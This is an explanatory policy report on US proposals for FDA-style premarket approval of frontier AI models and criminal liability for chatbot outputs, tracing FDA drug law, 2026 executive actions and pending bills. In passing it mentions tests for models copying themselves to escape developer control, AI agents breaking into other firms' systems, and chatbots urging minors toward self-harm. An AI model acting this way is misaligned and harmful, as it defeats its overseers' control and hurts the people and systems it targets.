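# An FDA for AI and Criminal Liability for What Models Say: Two US Proposals

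## What is being proposed, and how does the FDA work?

Two proposals recur in the American debate over how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One would require companies to get approval from a new federal agency before releasing powerful AI models, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling medicines. The other would make AI companies criminally liable when a model encourages or assists a crime. Some politicians back versions of both. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored one bill that would make the government test the most powerful models before release and another that would punish companies whose chatbots harm children.

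The models in question are general-purpose systems, like the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, that respond to almost any request. The response, or output, can be text, an image, computer code or an action such as sending an email. "Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable of these systems, though each bill defines the term differently, by computing power, cost, revenue or capability. A developer trains a model, and a deployer offers it to users. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT. A software firm that builds a homework helper on another company's model is only a deployer, and any liability bill must specify whether that firm, the developer or both are liable for what the helper tells a pupil.

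People use the slogan "FDA for AI" to mean different things. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, calls it a "blunt metaphor" and suggests asking which of the FDA's functions could carry over. That approach seems right, and it requires defining the terms first.

### Rule-breaking crimes and output crimes

Both proposals involve criminal law, which causes much confusion. An approval agency needs some way to punish companies that ignore it, and prison for their executives is one option. So a bill can include prison terms for AI executives without addressing what a model tells its users.

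Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone who violates or circumvents the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They described the bill as forthcoming in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sanders' office published on 3 September 2026. The offence would be a rule-breaking crime, meaning that a developer could commit it by going ahead without permission, even if the model never hurt anyone. Drug law already contains a crime of this kind. Shipping an unapproved drug is a federal offence, and executives can be held personally liable for it.

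An output crime is based on what a model said or did. The main federal example is Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed unanimously on 30 April 2026. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026). A broader proposal from Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, would reach any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that participates in a crime, according to *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* (CBS News).

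The two categories can overlap. An earlier text of the GUARD Act, reproduced by the bill-tracking site BillSponsor, would have made it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors into sexual conduct, with a fine of up to $100,000 per offence. A prosecutor could in principle have brought that charge before any child saw a bad message. Such a crime is similar to safety regulation, except that a jury, rather than an agency, decides afterwards how much risk was too much. Roll Call reported that the committee softened this part of the bill.

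A rule-breaking crime requires a rule, and usually an agency to write it. The prosecutor then mostly has to show that the company lacked permission. An output crime can exist without an agency, but the prosecutor has to connect a particular conversation to something the company did or knew.

### Civil liability, criminal liability and three kinds of permission

Liability can be civil or criminal. In a civil case, a private person or a government sues for money or a court order, and usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the government brings charges and must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. For most crimes, this includes proving mens rea, the state of mind that the offence requires (purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence). A convicted person can go to prison, while a convicted company can only be made to pay money, accept supervision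 or lose permission to operate.

Florida is pursuing OpenAI under both criminal and civil law. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Florida's attorney general said investigators would determine whether the company bears criminal responsibility for ChatGPT's part in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The state has also filed a civil suit under its trade-practices law. According to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state wants damages and an end to practices it considers deceptive and dangerous. The civil case can succeed even if the criminal investigation leads to no charges.

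The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) lists fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring among the possible penalties for Uthmeier's proposed new crime. The proposal would cover companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, so developers and deployers could both face charges. Uthmeier's office announced the plan without releasing the full legislative text, so the required state of mind, which matters most to a defendant, remained open.

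On the regulatory side, three words do different work:

- Registration means telling the government that a company or a product exists. The official who receives the form cannot refuse it on the merits.
- A licence is permission to carry on an activity, such as training or releasing models. The government can refuse it or take it back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for this in 2023: an agency that would license work above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence.
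- Premarket approval attaches to a product. The company may not sell it until an agency has judged the evidence for it sufficient.

The difference between a licence and approval would matter to a developer that releases several models a year. A licence might depend on the company's security and testing practices and cover everything it releases, whereas FDA-style approval is required for each new product. Real regimes mix these tools. The FDA, for example, registers drug factories as well as approving new drugs. The names can also be misleading. A vaccine "licence" is in effect a premarket approval, because the maker must first show that the product is safe, pure and potent.

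Testing before release amounts to approval only if somebody can act on the results. Hawley's other bill, which he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes daily fines for developers that deploy without complying. Developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying a model, but they would not have to convince an official that it is safe.

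### How two disasters built the gate

Congress gave the FDA the power to keep new drugs off the market after one drug disaster and tightened the law after another. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without checking whether it was poisonous. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. No law required a safety test, and the FDA could seize the stock only because a product called an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to file an application with evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that women in West Germany and dozens of other countries took during pregnancy. It caused severe limb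 defects in roughly ten thousand children before its makers pulled it from most markets in 1961 and 1962. It never went on general sale in the United States, largely because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept rejecting the application as incomplete, although the American firm had already given samples to more than a thousand doctors. Congress tightened the law in October 1962.

The two statutes differ in what happens when the agency does nothing. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically after a set period unless the FDA intervened. The Supreme Court opinion reproduced on FindLaw refers to the agency's power to "refuse to allow" an application to become effective. Kelsey had to keep finding grounds to restart a 60-day review period. Since 1962, drugs have needed FDA approval before they can be sold.

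The 1962 law also required proof that a drug works. This was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, which was a safety failure, but Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years holding hearings on drug prices and dubious remedies, and the scandal won his stalled bill enough votes to pass. Under the 1938 Act, the FDA could consider only safety. It had told the maker of Lutrexin that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify the claims of effectiveness, but still let the application take effect. After 1962, an expert panel found that the maker had not met the new standard, and the FDA moved to withdraw approval. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the agency's strict reading of the evidence rules but ruled that the company should get a hearing.

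### Permission to test, and the three phases

Under section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, nobody may ship a new drug across state lines without an approved application. Read strictly, the ban would stop a company from sending pills even to the doctors who run its trials. The company therefore files an investigational new drug application, which is technically a request for an exemption, according to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*. It contains animal studies, information about how the company makes the drug, and a detailed plan for the trials. The FDA says that a separate ethics panel, the institutional review board, must also approve the plan and check that participants will give informed consent.

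At this stage, the company can begin the trial without explicit approval 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA can impose a hold at any time, including partway through a study, if it finds an unreasonable risk to the participants. It must give its reasons in writing and reply within 30 days to the company's written request to lift the hold.

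Trials in people then run in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to see how the body handles it and what dose is tolerable. In Phase 2, they test it in patients, perhaps a few hundred, to look for early signs of benefit and find the right dose. Phase 3 is the large comparison on which approval usually depends. The law firm Daeryun Law says this phase has 1,000 to 3,000 participants or more, but trials for rare diseases can be far smaller.

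Before the main trials, the company can ask the FDA to agree in writing on their design and size. Once testing begins, the agency can go back on the agreement without the company's consent only if the division's director finds that a substantial scientific issue has emerged. The company therefore knows fairly early what it will have to show, which makes the risk of an expensive trial easier to accept.

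### The application and the burden of proof

A company satisfied with its results files a new drug application. The application can have up to 15 sections, covering the clinical data, the animal studies, the chemistry, the manufacturing controls, the statistics and the proposed label. FDA physicians, chemists, pharmacologists and statisticians review it. In hard cases, the agency may consult a committee of outside experts, but it does not have to follow their advice.

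The statute gives the agency 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether it is approvable. If the deadline passes with no answer, the company still has no approval and still cannot sell. The grounds for refusal show how heavily the U.S. Code leans against the applicant. The FDA must refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, and it must also refuse if:

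- the company did not run adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods;
- the results "do not show" that the drug is safe;
- the agency has too little information to decide;
- there is no substantial evidence that the drug does what its label claims.

None of these four grounds for refusal requires the FDA to prove harm, so it refuses an untested drug just as it refuses a dangerous one. A refused applicant can appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days, but the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

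Most advocates of an FDA for AI want to copy this allocation of the burden. Under ordinary American law, a company may release software whenever it likes, and a regulator or an injured person must show afterwards that something went wrong. The AI Now Institute notes that this usually happens only after a journalist, outside auditor or whistleblower has found the harm.

### What counts as substantial evidence

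"Substantial evidence" is defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect claimed for it. A well-controlled trial compares people who take the drug with similar people who do not, usually by assigning them at random and hiding who got which treatment. The purpose is to separate the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation," according to the regulation quoted in the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

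For decades the FDA read this as a demand for at least two trials, the second to check that the first result wasn't a fluke. It has been moving away from that reading since the 1990s. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would become the default. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reported that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years had already won approval on a single study, and BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* puts the figure at 66% for 2024. Most of those drugs treat cancer or rare diseases. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, expects the change to matter mainly for common conditions.

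Requiring a second trial greatly reduces the chance that a useless drug will pass. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug passes one trial by luck one time in 40, and two independent trials about one time in 1,600. Suppose that only one in ten drugs entering such trials works, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, one trial would pass 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. Requiring two trials would reduce that share to below 1%, but it would also miss a few more working drugs. The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 says more generally that one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when a drug looked unlikely to work beforehand.

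The draft therefore asks for "confirmatory evidence" alongside the single trial, such as results in a related disease, results for similar approved drugs, or a well-understood biological mechanism. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's advisory, notes that the new default could put the burden on the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The agency changed its starting assumption, not the statute, which has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence for years.

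So an approval standard can change considerably without a vote in Congress, and the officials who change it may not stay. Makary has left. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner in August 2026, and on 1 December Gardner (2026) reported another change of leadership in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. Some analysts took this to mean that the agency will have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

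### Approval for a stated use, and what happens afterwards

A drug must be proven to work, but that does not guarantee approval. Every drug has side effects, so in practice the FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks under the conditions of use on the label. It can approve a toxic drug for a lethal cancer but reject an equally toxic one for hay fever.

The FDA always approves a drug for a stated use. The label tells doctors what the drug is for, at what dose, who should not take it and what can go wrong, with the most serious risks in a box at the top. It must be accurate and not promotional. A company that wants to sell the same drug for a second disease needs new evidence and another approval. Doctors, however, may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes when they judge it appropriate, because the FDA regulates the product and leaves medical practice to the states. Approval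 therefore restricts what the company may claim far more than how people use the drug.

A trial with a few thousand participants is too small to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000, so the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after they go on sale. Companies, doctors and patients report harms to the agency, which also searches electronic health records for patterns. Some drugs win accelerated approval, a faster route that relies on an indirect sign of benefit, such as tumour shrinkage. Their makers must continue testing to confirm a real benefit, and the FDA can withdraw these drugs more easily than others if the benefit does not appear.

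Ordinary withdrawal requires notice and a hearing. The burden still partly favours the agency, which needs only new evidence that the drug "is not shown to be safe". If there is an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but may not delegate that power. The AI Now Institute judges the FDA much weaker after a drug goes on sale than before, both in its powers and in its record. By then the company already has the approval it needed from the agency and has revenue to defend, and patients and doctors have come to rely on the drug.

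### Time, cost and failure

The whole process takes around a decade. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* gives an average of 8.5 years from early laboratory work to approval. The trade group BIO and two partner firms analysed development programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found an average of 10.5 years, even though they counted only from the first human trial. These averages therefore depend heavily on which drugs are included.

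The FDA's own review accounts for a small part of that time. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the agency's costs, and in exchange the FDA, in its own words, "agrees to time frames". For a drug with a new active ingredient, the current goal is ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one, counted from 60 days after the application arrives. The fee for an application with clinical data has exceeded $4 million since 2024, but trials cost far more. Makary and Prasad put the cost of one pivotal study at $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. Estimates of the full cost of a new drug run from around $1 billion to well over $2 billion, depending mostly on how analysts count the cost of failed drugs.

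There are many failures. In BIO's data 7.9% of drugs that entered phase 1 eventually reached the market:

| Stage | Share that moved on |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 58% |
| FDA review | 91% |

The FDA rejects few of the drugs submitted to it. Most drugs that fail to reach the market are dropped earlier by the companies developing them, because their trials went badly or the market looks too small. If companies didn't need FDA approval to sell a drug, many of those trials would probably never take place, and some of the drugs that failed them would be on sale. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how much a premarket regulator does.

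### The lighter routes for medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, from bandages to software that reads X-rays, but under a more graduated system that Congress set up in 1976. The system sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple things such as tongue depressors, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including powered wheelchairs and much diagnostic software. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as heart valves. Makers of Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

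Most class II devices go through clearance, also called the 510(k) route after the section of the Act. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Both devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The company often needs no clinical trial, and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time. The weakness is that the older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, and so on back to products sold before 1976 that nobody had reviewed. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, a route called De Novo lets the FDA classify it based on evidence about the device itself. Competitors can then use that device as the comparison for their own clearance.

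A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but the makers of an AI product may want to retrain it every few months. Under the ordinary rules, a significant change to a device needs a new submission. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA authority to approve changes in advance. The company includes a plan in its submission for the device, listing the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the effect on patients if something goes wrong. For example, the maker of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans could commit to retraining it on images from more hospitals and to releasing an update only if accuracy stays above a set level. The maker could then release those updates without a new submission, but would need one to teach the program to look for tumours.

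This works when the maker can say beforehand what the product is for and how to measure whether it has improved. Even within medicine, the FDA has not yet decided how to handle generative AI, the kind that writes free text. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper suggesting a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how medical schools and hospitals train and examine doctors. A product would first be tested on benchmarks and then confirmed in clinical use, and it would be monitored after sale in proportion to its risk. The agency asked for public comment on this idea and on how to handle the general-purpose models underlying such products. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana has circulated a draft bill that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. Comments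 on the draft closed on 1 December.

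## Who has called for an FDA for AI, and how has the White House answered?

American lawyers were proposing an FDA for AI well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They mostly had self-driving cars and medical software in mind, and they disagreed about whether the agency should be able to keep a product off the market.

### Two proposals from law reviews

Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. A company that sold an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system caused even if the company had been careful. The victim could collect the full sum from any firm that had developed, distributed, sold or operated the system. If the system were certified, the victim would have to prove negligence.

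To get certified, a company would submit its test results and complete source code, and the agency would then run its own tests. Scherer wanted specialists to make this judgement because courts consider one accident at a time and rely on experts hired by the two sides. He thought a power to ban systems would stifle innovation. But he cited the FDA's drug programme as a stricter alternative, and said that approach might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

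Andrew Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed the stricter version in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Under his plan, nobody could sell or distribute certain classes of algorithm without the agency's approval. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures were in place against harmful misuse. Most software, such as programs that recommend films, would need no approval because its errors do little harm.

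Tutt argued that even the makers of machine-learning systems may be unable to predict or explain a mistake, because the systems learn from examples instead of following steps a programmer wrote. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities, and its engineers could only guess at the reason. Tesla had several theories about a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, but no firm answer. If nobody can explain a failure, it is hard to show who was at fault. Tutt therefore expected criminal law and civil suits to prove "no match" for such systems, and proposed approval as the better tool.

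### The Senate hearing of May 2023

By the time Congress took up the idea, the product to be regulated was a chatbot that people could use for almost anything. On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses on AI, and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked them what rules they would make if they were in charge.

Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency, audits by independent experts, and tests for specific dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape its developer's control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, giving the example of a product about to reach 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular high-risk uses and saw no need for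 a new agency.

The licence Altman proposed would have covered a developer's largest projects, while Marcus wanted a check on each widely used product. Both proposals required an agency that understood the technology. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would easily outwit an agency without scientific expertise. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a licensing body that September, but Congress did not enact it. Altman later became less enthusiastic, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

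### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and its poll

A much broader group repeated the demand in March 2026. More than 900 people have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, as have teachers' unions and evangelical organisations. One clause reads "Like drugs, chatbots must undergo pre-deployment testing", and it lists suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness and the escalation of acute crises among the harms to test for.

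Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed the declaration, has often made the same comparison in interviews. He argues that AI companies, like drug companies, should have to show that a product is safe before selling it. The chatbot clause is more modest. It requires tests but no particular result, and it names no agency. But for highly autonomous systems that humans might not be able to control, the signatories want an independent body to review the system before development begins and to have the authority to prohibit it. They also want criminal penalties for some executives.

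Evidence of public support comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. In the institute's wording, 74% agreed that chatbots should undergo safety testing before deployment for risks such as increased suicidal ideation and worsening mental health, "similar to how drugs are tested". On a separate item that comes closer to describing a regulator, 77% agreed that highly autonomous systems need review before development and independent oversight "with genuine authority".

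The exact figures are open to doubt because the pollster's client was campaigning for the answer, the testing item mentions frightening harms but no drawbacks such as delays or higher prices, and people tend to agree with survey statements. The institute also had to weight the answers heavily, which raised the margin of error to 4.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give. Still, only a very large bias could turn minority support into 74%. The wording of the testing item is a bigger problem, because a company could satisfy it by testing its own chatbot and releasing it whatever the results. The answer is therefore weak evidence of support for an agency that can block a release.

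### "Just like an FDA drug"

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to new regulators. In March it released a legislative framework that would promote innovation without creating new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its new model Mythos could quickly find and exploit flaws, some of them decades old, in widely used software. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on models with such abilities. He said they would go through a process and reach the public "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing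 everything Biden did*).

Taken literally, that would have put the burden of proof on developers. At the time, the government tested models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that worked by agreement with developers and had no power to stop a release. CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that same week, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* reports that CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations with about 30 staff.

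Within about two weeks, the administration had dropped the idea of proof before release. The draft order Trump was due to sign on 21 May only invited companies to submit their models, according to The Washington Times (2026). He then postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. The postponement followed calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to reports that Mitchell (2026) cites in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

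### What the June order does

Trump signed the scaled-back version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It is mainly a cybersecurity order. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

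The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes the access period as the 30 days before public release. Under the order's text, however, the government gets the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, and the public release may come later still. The framework seems intended to give defenders a head start in fixing software. The section does not direct officials to decide whether the model should go on sale.

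| | FDA approval of a new drug | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every company that wants to sell one | Developers that volunteer |
| What officials assess | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Hacking ability |
| What they decide | Whether the company may sell it | Whether the model counts as "covered" |
| If the evidence is poor | The drug stays off the market | No consequence specified |

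Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, criticised the gap in the last row, saying companies had no clear guidance on what would happen once a test found a threat. The declaration calls for companies to test whether chatbots encourage suicide, but a chatbot that does would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Section 3(c) drew the most attention. It provides that nothing in the section shall be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing requirement, which is narrower than the ban on licensing it is often called. Congress can still create such a requirement, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The legal site Just Security argues that the clause conceded little, because a president could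 not lawfully impose such a permit system without authority from Congress.

The hacking test may matter more than the clause to supporters of an approval agency. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous models, and that the order creates one. However, the benchmark covers only hacking, and outsiders cannot check it while it stays classified.

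Section 4, which bears on the proposal for criminal liability, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It targets users and creates no new offence for developers.

### Approval in practice

Ten days after the signing, the administration imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This forced Anthropic to disable both models temporarily, as Lee (2026) recounts in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it was acting under pressure and did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

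Critics on both the left and the right said this amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claims that the voluntary programme had in practice become involuntary preapproval. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes much the same complaint about the framework that followed in August.

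The description seems to fit the effect, since two leading companies could not offer their best models to everyone without official consent. But the procedure was nothing like the FDA's. A drug company knows in advance what it has to prove, gets written reasons if the FDA puts its trials on hold, and can appeal a refusal in court. The AI companies had no published standard to meet. Both objected that the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

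On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." He said a central agency would slow AI development because companies would need lawyers to get each release through (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). The government had held back models from two companies a few weeks earlier, so his promise was more about not creating an agency than about what officials would do.

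### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

Complaints about improvised decisions led to a more orderly plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), published on 20 July. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and that polices them under SEC supervision. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and the President had not yet seen it.

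Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal days earlier. Under his proposal, independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and government laboratories would help develop tests for cyber and biological threats. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it.

Such a body could in principle be as strict as the FDA, since FINRA can expel a firm from the brokerage business. But FINRA's power rests on securities law, so an AI version with the same power would probably need an act of Congress. The officials' plan also left open what the regulator would test and how it would be funded.

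The framework that the White House presented to companies on 4 August had no such watchdog. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that a mix of administration officials would run the reviews and that developers could submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

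These details come from leaks, because the administration chose not to publish the document. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September a coalition asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see the document before writing a law. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

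### "They're going to police themselves"

By September several companies' AI agents had broken into other firms' systems, and pressure for a public response was growing. On 29 September Trump met technology leaders and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) sets out what each company agreed to have:

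- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor;
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to police themselves." He called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord has no penalties, and a developer that fails its audit can still release the model. It also does not specify who picks the auditors or what standard they should apply.

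The accord allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start", while Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. So, as of early December 2026, the administration supports voluntary government review and company-hired auditors, and opposes a licensing agency. It also keeps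 the export-control powers it used to stop Anthropic in June.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is a mandate to do something about AI, but opposing a nearby data centre doesn't imply support for premarket approval.

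The new majority can decide which bills get hearings and votes. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is already reworking a bipartisan frontier-AI bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Trump can still veto whatever passes. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Unless Trump changes his mind, a compulsory approval agency is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

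Congress can conduct oversight without the President's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, and incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. The unpublished August framework is an obvious target, although the administration could resist handing over the parts it has classified.

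## How would the bills in Congress license or block AI models?

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Only a few would let the government keep a model off the market, and they differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a developer could not release a finished model until a new department approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, the developer could release the model unless the Secretary of Commerce blocked it. The bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal falls between these two.

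| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte–Trahan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | "Advanced" AI, at a threshold the new department can move | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger developers |
| Who decides? | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Department of Energy runs the testing programme | Secretary of Commerce |
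| Can the developer release the model? | Not until the department approves it | Not until the developer complies with the programme | Yes, unless the Secretary stops it |
| Who has to prove what? | The developer must win approval | The developer must supply information, but need not prove safety | The Secretary must justify an order |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, fines, forfeiture, dissolution of the company | Daily fines | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and criminal charges if wilful |
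| Status in early December 2026 | H.R. 10538, in committee | S. 2938, introduced September 2025, not passed | H.R. 9925, in committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |

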